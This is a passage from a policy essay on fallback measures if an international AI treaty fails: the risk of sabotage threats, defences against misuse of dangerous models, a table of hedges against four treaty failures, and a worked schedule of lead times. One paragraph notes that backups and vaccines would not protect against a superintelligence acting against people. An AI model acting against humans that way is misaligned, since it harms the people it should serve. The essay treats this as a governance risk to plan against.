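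The threat of sabotage also interferes with other hedges. A list of declared data centres can be used to plan bombings as well as inspections, so a state that expects an attack will be less willing to provide the list. Governments that want declarations should avoid making sabotage a routine policy.

### Preparing society for misuse

Treaties and threats do little about a small group that has already downloaded a dangerous model, but defences reduce the harm it can do. Software companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and hospitals can keep offline backups and practise restoring them. DNA suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous sequences to customers who have no good reason to order them. Governments can improve disease surveillance, store protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly.

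These measures work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none. They therefore still help if someone outside state control can do what the treaty forbids, and they limit the damage if the treaty's other assumptions fail. They also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if the feared attack never comes.

Defence costs much more than a hotline, and somebody has to keep paying for it even in years without a major incident. It also takes time, and a hospital with old machines and no security staff may not be ready in the few months before open models catch up with closed ones. The weakest organisations therefore need help before a capability that could be used to attack them becomes public, perhaps through early access to models that have it.

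Research on defences can backfire. Studying how a germ might spread can give attackers useful knowledge, and secret biodefence work can look like a weapons programme to other states. Politicians may also cite good defences as a reason to delay limits on AI. Supporters of a halt have a more basic objection, which is that backups and vaccines would not protect people from a superintelligence acting against them. If they are right about the danger, these defences can reduce the harm from weaker systems but cannot replace a ban.

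### One failed link and what to start first

The table shows which hedges would still help if one of the four claims behind a treaty failed:

| Hedge | States cannot find the chips | States cannot tell what chips do | Governments cannot control developers | Outsiders can do the forbidden thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes | Only for incidents officials know about | Yes |
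| Warning signs and research exchange | Yes | Yes | Partly; developers hold the data | Yes |
| Agreement on known sites | Only for large sites | Only with shutdowns or resident inspectors | No, without new laws | No |
| Jointly verified data centre | Only for declared work | No, except to test open models | No, without new laws | No |
| Joint verification research | Yes | Yes; it becomes urgent | Little | Little |
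| Threat of sabotage | No; it needs targets | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Defences against misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; the main hedge |

Suppose that by mid-2028 no monitoring equipment has survived an independent attack, so the trigger for stalled pilots goes off. States can still find large data centres, but they cannot tell what the chips are computing. Suppose also that the parties expect the forbidden capability to come within reach in 36 months. Subtracting each hedge's lead time from 36 months gives the latest date for starting it. The lead times here are rough assumptions for the sake of the example:

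| Hedge | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and disease surveillance | 60 months | 24 months ago |
| A second design for monitoring equipment | 36 months | Now |
| Laws and staff for resident inspectors | 24 months | In 12 months |
| Repairs to critical software and tested backups | 18 months | In 18 months |
| Declarations of large sites, with visits | 9 months | In 27 months |
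| Fully working incident channel | 3 months | In 33 months |

The latest start is only a limit, and some measures should begin sooner. The incident channel could wait almost three years by this calculation, but the parties should finish it first because it costs little and an accident could happen at any time. Work on biological defences should also start immediately. They will not be complete in time, but a partly built surveillance system is better than none.

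Engineers should begin the second equipment design at the same time, and it should not share the weakness that made the first fail. If the same flaw in a trusted computer broke every pilot, another device containing that computer would offer little protection against a repeat failure. Working jointly with Chinese engineers would add some delay, but if only one side had tested a system, the whole process might have to be repeated before the other side would accept it.

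Declarations come next, well before their deadline, because inspectors need to know which sites to enter. Legislatures can pass inspection laws while owners register their data centres. Until resident inspectors arrive, the parties could limit the agreement to very large training runs and have owners switch off chips whose use nobody can explain. Software repairs can proceed at the same time, since different people would do them.

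The shared data centre can be used only for testing open models, because its more ambitious version depends on the trusted computers that have just failed. Sabotage ranks last among the hedges, because a new threat to attack data centres would come just as the parties were asking one another to list their locations. Intelligence agencies should still look for secret projects, since their findings help every other hedge.
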